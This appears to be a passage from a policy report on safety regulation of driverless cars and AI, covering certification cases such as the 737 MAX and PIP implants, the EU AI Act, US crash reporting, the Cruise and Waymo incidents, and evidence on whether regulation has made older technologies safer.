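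Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US transportation department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. That same year, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

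The members of Boeing's unit had the access an outside auditor would want, but they lacked the freedom to use it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to aircraft manufacturers but changed the terms. The FAA must now approve each employee who does this work on its behalf, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with them. The agency may not delegate decisions about new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.

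In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, reducing the scope for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had put it back without four bolts. Boeing could find no record of the panel's removal, so an auditor sampling removal records could not have selected that job for review.

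The FAA took over the final sign-off of each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing sign off some aircraft again, in alternate weeks. It also renewed Boeing's wider delegation in 2025 for three years, so Boeing employees still act for the regulator in 2026.

### The PIP breast implants

An outside auditor can also fail if it looks only at what the company prepares. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to at least 300,000 women worldwide. European law required it to hire a "notified body", a private organisation a government has designated to check products before sale. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company.

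TÜV Rheinland examined the design file for PIP's implants, which described an approved medical silicone, and regularly audited the company's quality system at the factory. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the evidence that they were filling most of the implants with a cheaper gel of their own, made from industrial ingredients. The auditors saw records that matched the file. They didn't cut open an implant or compare the amount of approved silicone PIP had bought with the number of implants it had sold.

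Surgeons had noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often. Inspectors from the French medical regulator visited the company in March 2010, found the unapproved materials and stopped sales. A British government review later estimated that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no long-term toxic effects. A French court sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud.

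The courts then had to decide what duties a certifier has to people who rely on its certificate. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the rules of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. It had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and was itself a victim of the fraud, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

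The European Commission called for unannounced audits in 2013, and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 2021, made them compulsory. A notified body must visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of devices or material from the production line. The same person generally may not lead a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row. Authorities also examine the notified bodies more closely. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, after complaints about its cost and delays.

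These reforms resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body. Testing a sample also works better for implants than for software. A laboratory can identify the wrong silicone from a few grams, but an auditor who confirms that a car contains the approved software learns only that the company didn't substitute another version.

### When the EU AI Act requires an outside body

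The European Union's AI Act uses notified bodies less than the law on implants does. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Who checks a system against these requirements before sale depends on its use.

| Type of high-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
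| Biometric systems, if suitable standards don't exist or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body |
| Other uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, exam marking and safety components in the management of road traffic | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often a notified body |

Cars and aircraft fall largely outside these procedures because the Act leaves them to type approval and aviation law. The Commission is to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules in those areas.

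A provider that assesses itself must check its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and then sign a declaration. Authorities can inspect the documentation later. A company could therefore put into service AI that helps control a city's traffic signals before any outsider has examined it. Where the Act requires a notified body, that body gets access to the training and test data, can run its own tests, and can examine the model itself if other means aren't enough. However, the provider chooses which notified body to use.

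What either kind of check establishes depends largely on harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers. For example, the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". A standard could specify how to test for this, or it could only require the provider to choose a measure and document it. In the second case, an assessor could confirm compliance without learning how often the system fails.

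The standards were late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that depend on them. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish. Until these dates, no provider has to complete either kind of assessment under the Act.

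### The American plan for independent assessors

The United States came close to a national scheme for outside review of driverless vehicles. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies would have had to include an independent assessor's report in their applications and, once admitted, report regularly on their vehicles' performance. In return, they could have used a new route to exemptions from existing vehicle standards.

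The assessor had to decide which industry standards were relevant and how far the company met them. It had to examine the safety case, including its list of risks, its performance indicators and the accuracy of its software tools. It also had to review the safety management system and judge whether leaders fostered "a positive safety culture". One of NHTSA's examples was a company that says it welcomes reports of problems but whose leaders put deadlines first.

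To limit conflicts of interest, the proposal would have disqualified an assessor that had a financial stake in the company, that belonged to someone with an interest in the result, or whose fee depended on the outcome. A company that had ended an earlier assessment would have had to disclose this, so that it couldn't secretly look for a more favourable one. NHTSA would also have been allowed to question the assessor directly. These rules would have exposed some of the behaviour that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, but they didn't include random assignment or central payment, so an assessor that wanted more work from the industry would still have had a reason to be lenient.

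NHTSA said that the assessor's view would inform its decision but not settle it, and that admission to the programme "would not be an assurance of safety". The agency said existing test methods could not conclusively determine whether an automated driving system was safe. It expected the review to show how rigorously a company had worked.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the agency had wanted to oversee a large share of driverless operations but concluded from the comments that few companies would take part. The carmakers' trade group warned that for most of them the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be mandatory. Commenters also raised concerns about the independent assessor,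 which NHTSA had considered essential. According to Venable, the agency said newer measures, such as faster exemptions and simplified crash reporting, served its aims better.

Faster exemptions and crash reports don't replace third-party assessment. A company can still hire an assessor, but no federal rule requires it to do so or to publish an unfavourable result. The objection about low participation applies to any voluntary scheme, since the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join. It doesn't apply to compulsory assessment, though NHTSA might need new powers from Congress to make assessment a condition of sale.

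### Autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover military systems, and in the United States the checks on them are mostly internal. The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define a minimum level because the department thinks the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

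Before developing an autonomous weapon, the part of the US military that wants it generally needs approval from senior officials responsible for policy and research, and from the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group has to approve it again before anyone uses it in the field. The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, and that operators can understand and stop it. If its software changes substantially, testers have to evaluate it again. Some weapons don't need the senior review, including certain human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

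The same department therefore writes the rule, tests the weapon, decides whether it passes and then uses it. The department has some reason to test carefully, since a weapon that fails can kill the soldiers near it. This incentive protects civilians in a war zone less, and they have no part in the review. An urgent need for the weapon also puts pressure on everyone in the process at once.

In 1983 Congress created an office for operational testing within the US defence department. Its director doesn't report to the people who buy the weapons, and sends findings to Congress as well as to the secretary of defence. In May 2025 the secretary ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about half. Congress has also required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Lawmakers can use these reports to ask why the department approved or exempted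 a weapon, but much of the test evidence is classified, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis.

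## Incident reporting and monitoring after release

Before release, a regulator can only predict how a driverless car will behave in use. Crash reports and other monitoring can show whether those predictions were right. This monitoring matters most in the United States, where no federal authority approves driverless cars before they go on the road.

### The American crash-reporting order

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required crash reports under its Standing General Order. The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026 and include carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if automated driving or driver assistance was on within the 30 seconds before impact. This window includes crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact, which otherwise would not have to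 be reported.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets two deadlines:

- Within five days, a company must report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, this also applies if any vehicle needs a tow.
- By the 15th of the following month, it must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Smaller damage counts only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

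The five days begin when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from any source, including a news story or an unverified complaint. A late, incomplete or false report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Earlier versions of the order were stricter. Companies had to report the worst crashes within a day and file a report every month even if nothing had happened. The 2025 amendment ended both duties and added the $1,000 threshold. It also usually requires only one report when two companies are responsible for the same car. NHTSA says reports of minor crashes seldom gave it anything to act on. But if another driver rear-ends a robotaxi and causes $800 of damage, nobody now has to report it, and a robotaxi that often brakes for no reason might have many such crashes.

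The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the amendment. Companies also don't have to answer a federal request for information unless the White House budget office has approved it. NHTSA requested another three years of approval in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which leaves the order unchanged. The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, and had intended to propose one in November 2025, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's summary. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) shows that the proposal was still planned in July 2026.

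### Why the counts give no crash rate

Suppose one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 10. If the first drove 50 million miles and the second drove one million, the second crashes five times as often per mile. Since federal rules don't require companies to report mileage, the order's data can't show this difference.

Several organisations asked NHTSA to change the order this year, and the agency refused to add a mileage requirement. It describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for a single alarming crash, but even an early warning about a trend requires mileage, because a company whose crash reports double while its mileage triples is probably getting safer. California already collects mileage. According to a State Assembly paper, permit holders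 logged more than 9 million test miles there in the year to November 2025.

Companies also differ in the share of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and records almost everything they do, but a privately owned car with driver assistance may send its maker no data after a crash. Consumer Reports describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one detects 95 while the other detects 30, the one that detects more will look about three times as dangerous.

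Consumer Reports wants to require companies to detect crashes involving their vehicles whenever they have the technical ability. NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice, pointing out that notice from any source counts. This doesn't address companies that arrange to receive as little notice as possible.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. Outsiders need the software version to see whether an update caused a run of crashes, and the narrative to work out who did what. In 2025 Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes while Waymo let NHTSA publish its own, so researchers could examine Waymo's crashes much more closely than Tesla's. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers not to treat the data as statistically representative.

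NHTSA sees the full incident reports and compares them with police records, news stories and complaints. It rejected calls for independent verification because checking each report first would delay warnings.

### Monitoring under UN Regulation 185

Under UN Regulation 185, a manufacturer will have to monitor its vehicles in use, notify the authority of the most serious events ("critical occurrences"), and report periodically on others. The EU's own regulation already has similar requirements, including a one-month deadline for reporting serious occurrences that need a remedy. Reportable events include driving outside the operational design domain (ODD) and failing to reach a safe stop. Authorities can therefore learn about some failures that involve no collision, which the American order doesn't cover.

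The UN text needs corrections before authorities can apply it consistently. In a paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain found that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent, that the reporting templates classify damage in conflicting ways, and that some measurements lack units.

One of the criteria is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. It predicts the severity of injuries fairly well for people inside the vehicle but poorly for people outside it. An 1,800 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h slows by only about 1 km/h. A threshold high enough to exclude scraped bumpers would also exclude that crash, so the rules need a separate trigger for pedestrians.

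The European Commission has proposed clearer, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence. It also wants manufacturers to have an emergency plan for fleet-wide failures, and it wants monitoring findings to lead explicitly to corrective action and a review of the approval. Without that link, a manufacturer could comply by filing reports that nobody acts on.

### Looking for warnings before a crash

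Crash counts are a lagging indicator because they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators measure events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses. In October 2026 the Commission presented a test of two possible leading indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision. The test used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded volunteers' ordinary driving with cameras and sensors.

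The Commission scored each indicator by how well it separated crashes from normal driving. If one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the crash would score as riskier about 88% of the time using distance to the vehicle ahead and about 83% using time to collision, compared with 50% by guessing.

These scores are good, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. An indicator with a score of 88% might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, a million stretches contain ten crashes. The indicator would flag eight of them, along with about 200,000 stretches without a crash.

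Leading indicators are more useful for comparing fleets or software versions. A study of human drivers recorded almost four near-crashes for every crash, so a regulator that counted near-crashes could detect a change with about a quarter of the driving it would need if it counted crashes. This works only if near-crashes and crashes rise and fall together for software as they do for people, which a study of human drivers can't show. A company could also improve its score by making its cars brake earlier and harder, which might cause more rear-end crashes. NHTSA doesn't collect reports of near-misses, because reporting them would be extra work for companies.

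### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

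Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials. A law firm Cruise later hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video in these meetings, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company's first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left it out.

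California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October, 11 days after the crash. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video on 3 October. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid a further $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December. The cars never returned to large-scale driverless service, so it is not known whether the fix worked.

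Cruise filed the report that was due within a day, but the deadline was of little use because the report omitted the most important fact. The penalties give other companies a reason to be more candid. A law could rely less on candour by requiring companies to hand over the complete sensor recording of any crash that injures someone, from a minute before the impact until someone has secured the car.

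### Waymo and school buses

In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Most of the later evidence came from the Austin school district's bus cameras. By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined.

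None of these events was a crash, so the federal order did not require Waymo to report them. The company recalled its software in December 2025, about three months after the Atlanta video, but the bus cameras recorded more violations in January. That month the NTSB opened its own investigation. It found that in one case a car had prompted a remote employee to say whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals on. The employee wrongly answered no, so better recognition software alone would not have prevented that violation.

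By July 2026, the failures had become part of the argument for new rules. Claims Journal listed them among the incidents that preceded NHTSA's plan to test how automated cars behave.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

A second set of failures raised the question of whether a regulator could tell that a fix had worked. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars entered construction zones on California freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past ramp closure signs. The recall filing described more than a dozen incursions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

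Waymo updated its software and returned to the freeways in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any of the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

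Later that month the company announced two more recalls, reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes, a problem that still had no final fix at the end of the month. The other was for vehicles failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

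California acted within six days of the Route 101 incident, even though Waymo's overall injury-crash rate is far below that of human drivers. The state had closed Cruise's whole service, but here it could restrict freeway driving alone. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the state's updated rules also broaden data reporting. They let officials order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and a company whose cars don't leave can face restrictions on its permit.

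The first fix lasted little more than three months. Testing it by road driving alone would have been slow. To show with 95% confidence that its update had cut incursions by 90%, Waymo would have needed, by the zero-failure formula, as much incursion-free driving as the old software would have taken to have 30 incursions. The old software had a little over a dozen on record, so the test would have required about twice the freeway driving that produced them.

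Staged closures are faster, because a company could send cars with backup drivers past hundreds of arrangements of cones, signs and lorries in a few weeks. California now requires Waymo, before its cars return, to provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Officials should choose some of the staged arrangements themselves, so that Waymo can't tune its software to them in advance.

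### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and hazards, even those that caused no harm. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. If someone reports an inadvertent mistake within ten days, the FAA generally waives any fine or suspension. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or people with a recent violation.

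The US Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 reports a year. Because they are voluntary, they can't show how often a problem occurs, but they can reveal hazards before anyone dies. Incident reports also depend on what people choose to write. The day before the 2018 Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same 737 MAX had the same malfunction and recovered. Their written report to the airline's engineers mentioned some warnings but left out the most serious one, and the airline kept the aircraft in service.

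A similar system could work for people who work with driverless cars. A remote employee who gave the wrong answer about a school bus, or a technician who noticed a loose sensor, might report it if they could not be fired for reporting it. An independent body could then pass the lesson to every operator without naming the company.

Promising not to act on reports in exchange for receiving them is harder to justify for companies than for pilots. A pilot gains little from an honest mistake, while a robotaxi company earns money from every trip it makes before fixing a fault. If California had promised not to act on reports of freeway incursions, it might have received more of them but would have given up its power to stop the driving. Confidential reporting is therefore better as an addition to compulsory reporting than as a replacement.

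### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems in many fields to report "serious incidents" to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Cars remain largely under vehicle law, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties.

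| | US crash-reporting order | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that NHTSA names | Anyone in aviation who chooses to | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What they report | Crashes above set thresholds | Mistakes and hazards, with or without harm | Serious harm or breaches of rights |
| Deadline | Five days, or the 15th of the next month | Ten days, to qualify for protection | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or disruption of infrastructure |
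| Can the regulator use a report against the reporter? | Yes | Generally not | Yes |

Article 73 requires a report only once the provider has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, although the deadlines in the table limit how long the provider can take. Causation is harder to judge than whether an airbag deployed. If a hospital's AI system ranks a patient as less urgent and the patient dies, the provider has to decide whether an earlier examination would probably have saved them. The American order avoids this problem by requiring a crash report whatever the cause.

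The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This protects evidence that a routine software update might erase.

The Article 73 duty to report incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so the EU's postponement of the high-risk rules delays it too, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, there will be no Article 73 reports to show whether its definitions work.

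### Disproving a safety claim

Incident reports can disprove a safety claim much sooner than they can establish one. Suppose a company claims that its cars have no more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To establish this with 95% confidence, it needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. But two fatal crashes in the first 35 million miles would put the claim in serious doubt, because a fleet at the maximum claimed rate would have less than a 5% chance of two or more in that distance. A fleet with ten times that rate would have an 86% chance.

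Incident reports can disprove claims about specific behaviour even faster. Nobody knows how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in Austin, so the 19 violations don't give a rate, but they were enough to show that the cars did not stop reliably. An absence of reports is much weaker evidence of safety, especially if reporting depends on the company's own cars to detect the failure.

The worst failures may come without useful warning. If a fault that could make thousands of cars crash at once appears on average once every ten years, a regulator that watches for two years has an 82% chance of not seeing it. Smaller incidents sometimes reveal a shared weakness, as in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stuck at dark traffic lights across the city. But a faulty update could cause fifty crashes in one day, too quickly for the first to serve as a warning.

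A regulator can limit that harm without predicting the fault by requiring companies to release updates in stages. Suppose a bad update causes one severe crash per 10,000 miles. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 130 miles a day, it would cause about 52 severe crashes on the first day. If only 50 cars received it, they would have about two severe crashes in three days, and the company could then withdraw it. Staged release doesn't help if the fault appears only in conditions that the first 50 cars never meet, such as an earthquake.

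## Whether regulation has made other technologies safer

Driverless cars are too new to show whether regulating them reduces harm. Older technologies have decades of injury and accident records, but a fall in accidents after a law takes effect is weak evidence that the law caused it. Equipment and working habits often improve anyway, so a fair test must compare the regulated companies or products with similar ones that the law did not affect.

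### Random inspections in California

Ordinary records can't show whether workplace inspections prevent injuries. Inspectors often visit after an accident or an unusually bad year, and the following year would probably have been better even if nobody had come. Levine, an economist at Berkeley, explained to Congress that choosing which workplaces to inspect at random avoids this problem, as random assignment does in a clinical trial (Levine 2012).

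California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some employers in high-injury industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected, using workers' compensation claims from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 16%. The cost of injury claims fell by 26%. They found no effect on sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings or the firms' survival, though a sample of this size could miss a small effect.

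The agency chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from, so they matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, rates the causal evidence as moderate because the comparison group was not random. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

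The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, the sample was 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces. Over four years, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The lottery is the stronger design, so the true effect of an inspection may be smaller than the Californian figure suggests. Inspections could still be worth the money, since each cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 injuries, or about $4,300 per injury prevented.

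California requires employers to run an injury prevention programme, a simple form of safety management system. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that researchers at RAND found that injuries fell by 20% at workplaces after inspectors cited them for breaking the programme's specific requirements. But they found no evidence that the statewide death rate fell after the rule came in, and concluded that many employers had not heard of it, did not fear the penalties, or both. The duty to manage safety seems to have reduced injuries most where inspectors checked compliance.

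### Vehicle standards and lives saved

Researchers can compare car models built just before and just after a safety feature was introduced, because both are on the same roads at the same time. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) combines many such comparisons, made by NHTSA over four decades, and estimates that safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012.

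His method starts with the people who died and estimates how many more would have died without each technology. Suppose 381 drivers wearing seat belts died in head-on collisions in cars with airbags. Airbags reduce the risk of death in such crashes by about 25%, so without them 510 drivers would have died. Belts reduce the risk by 42%, so without airbags or belts 879 would have died. Replacing the energy-absorbing steering column with a rigid one, as in a 1960 car, would have raised the number to 1,000. The three technologies together therefore saved 619 lives.

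Kahane credits 547,938 of the lives saved, or 89%, to equipment covered by a federal standard already in force when the vehicle was built. That share overstates the law's effect, because manufacturers would have fitted some of this equipment anyway. For example, they first offered electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, on light trucks in 1999. More than half of new light trucks had it by 2008, the year before the federal requirement began, yet Kahane credits the standard with any life stability control saved in a 2012 truck. Manufacturers may also add equipment early because they expect a rule, and Kahane attributes the lives this saves to voluntary installation, which understates the law's effect.

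Other laws contributed too. Seat belts account for more than half of the total, but they only work when people wear them. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, largely because states began requiring people to wear seat belts. Kahane also calls his total a "hypothetical estimate". If deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the same people.

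In a later NHTSA study, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) try to separate what the law caused from what manufacturers did voluntarily. They attribute 63% of the $16.3 trillion in net benefits from 1968 to 2019 to the agency's requirements. This share is measured in dollars and includes injuries and damage, so it isn't directly comparable with Kahane's 89%, which is a share of lives saved. NHTSA's press release about the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths over the same period.

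The pass-or-fail vehicle safety standards that critics call too narrow have done a great deal of good. One reason is that an airbag or a steering column works in much the same way in every car of a given model, so a crash test result tends to carry over to the road. Another is that NHTSA later evaluated 44 technologies against crash data and found a significant benefit of some kind for 37 of them. Repeating the compliance tests could not have identified the other seven.

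### Offshore oil after safety cases became compulsory

Britain's offshore industry has the longest record under compulsory safety cases, which the government introduced after the Piper Alpha disaster. The 1992 rules took effect on 31 May 1993, though existing installations had until November 1995 to comply. They made it an offence to operate an installation unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted its safety case.

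No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since, but this is weaker evidence that the new law worked than it seems. The industry had produced oil and gas for about 20 years before Piper Alpha. If such disasters happened on average once every 20 years and the new law changed nothing, there would still be a 19% chance of none in the 33 years since 1993.

Oil and gas leaks are more common than explosions and can lead to them, so they are a better measure of safety. Acheampong et al. studied leaks between 1995 and 2011 and found a significant decline after controlling for the type, age and location of installations. Energy Voice reports an average fall of 3.2% a year, which amounts to about 40% over the period. It also reports the researchers as saying that there had previously been "very little" empirical evidence on the question.

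The decline is consistent with safety cases having worked, but doesn't prove that they did. The law applied to every installation, so there is no comparison group. There is also little data from before the law, because the leak database described in HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* starts on 1 October 1992, only eight months before the rules took effect. Technology, oil prices and the workforce also changed during these years.

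A comparison with another country would be little better as evidence of whether regulation improves safety. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes calls for the United States to adopt something like the British system after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. But American and British operators drill different wells and report incidents under different rules, so a gap between their leak rates could have many causes.

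Official evaluations rely heavily on judgement. In the 1990s, HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* found "a substantial reduction in risk" and put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. HSE ran the regime it was assessing. The UK government later reviewed a 2015 update to the rules through surveys, workshops and interviews with operators, safety representatives and inspectors. Most considered a safety case the most effective way to control major hazards. These respondents knew the industry well, but they had all spent years working within the system.

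A change in reporting can easily look like a change in safety. Operators reported 92 offshore hydrocarbon leaks in 2024 and 67 in 2025, none of them major, according to HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026), which contains provisional data. But 30 of the 2024 leaks and 11 of the 2025 leaks counted only because of reporting rules that began as an EU directive. Excluding those leaks, the total fell from 62 to 56, which could easily be chance.

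The long decline may also have stopped. In May 2025, HSE (2025) told an industry committee that performance on leaks was getting worse or at best levelling off. That December, HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) warned that inspectors were still finding serious failings in how crews seal off equipment before working on it. An operator with an accepted safety case can still have these failings, so the case is only useful if somebody keeps checking the platform against it.

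### Aviation's target of one in a billion

Commercial flying is the strongest case for regulation. According to a book review published by LSE, airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, and the same rate per mile today would mean more than 7,000 a year. The industry became far safer while governments regulated almost every part of it, from aircraft design to pilots' working hours.

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must consider how each system could fail and how bad the result would be. The worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be. A standard called DO-178C then sets how much checking the software needs:

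| Worst result of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
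| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

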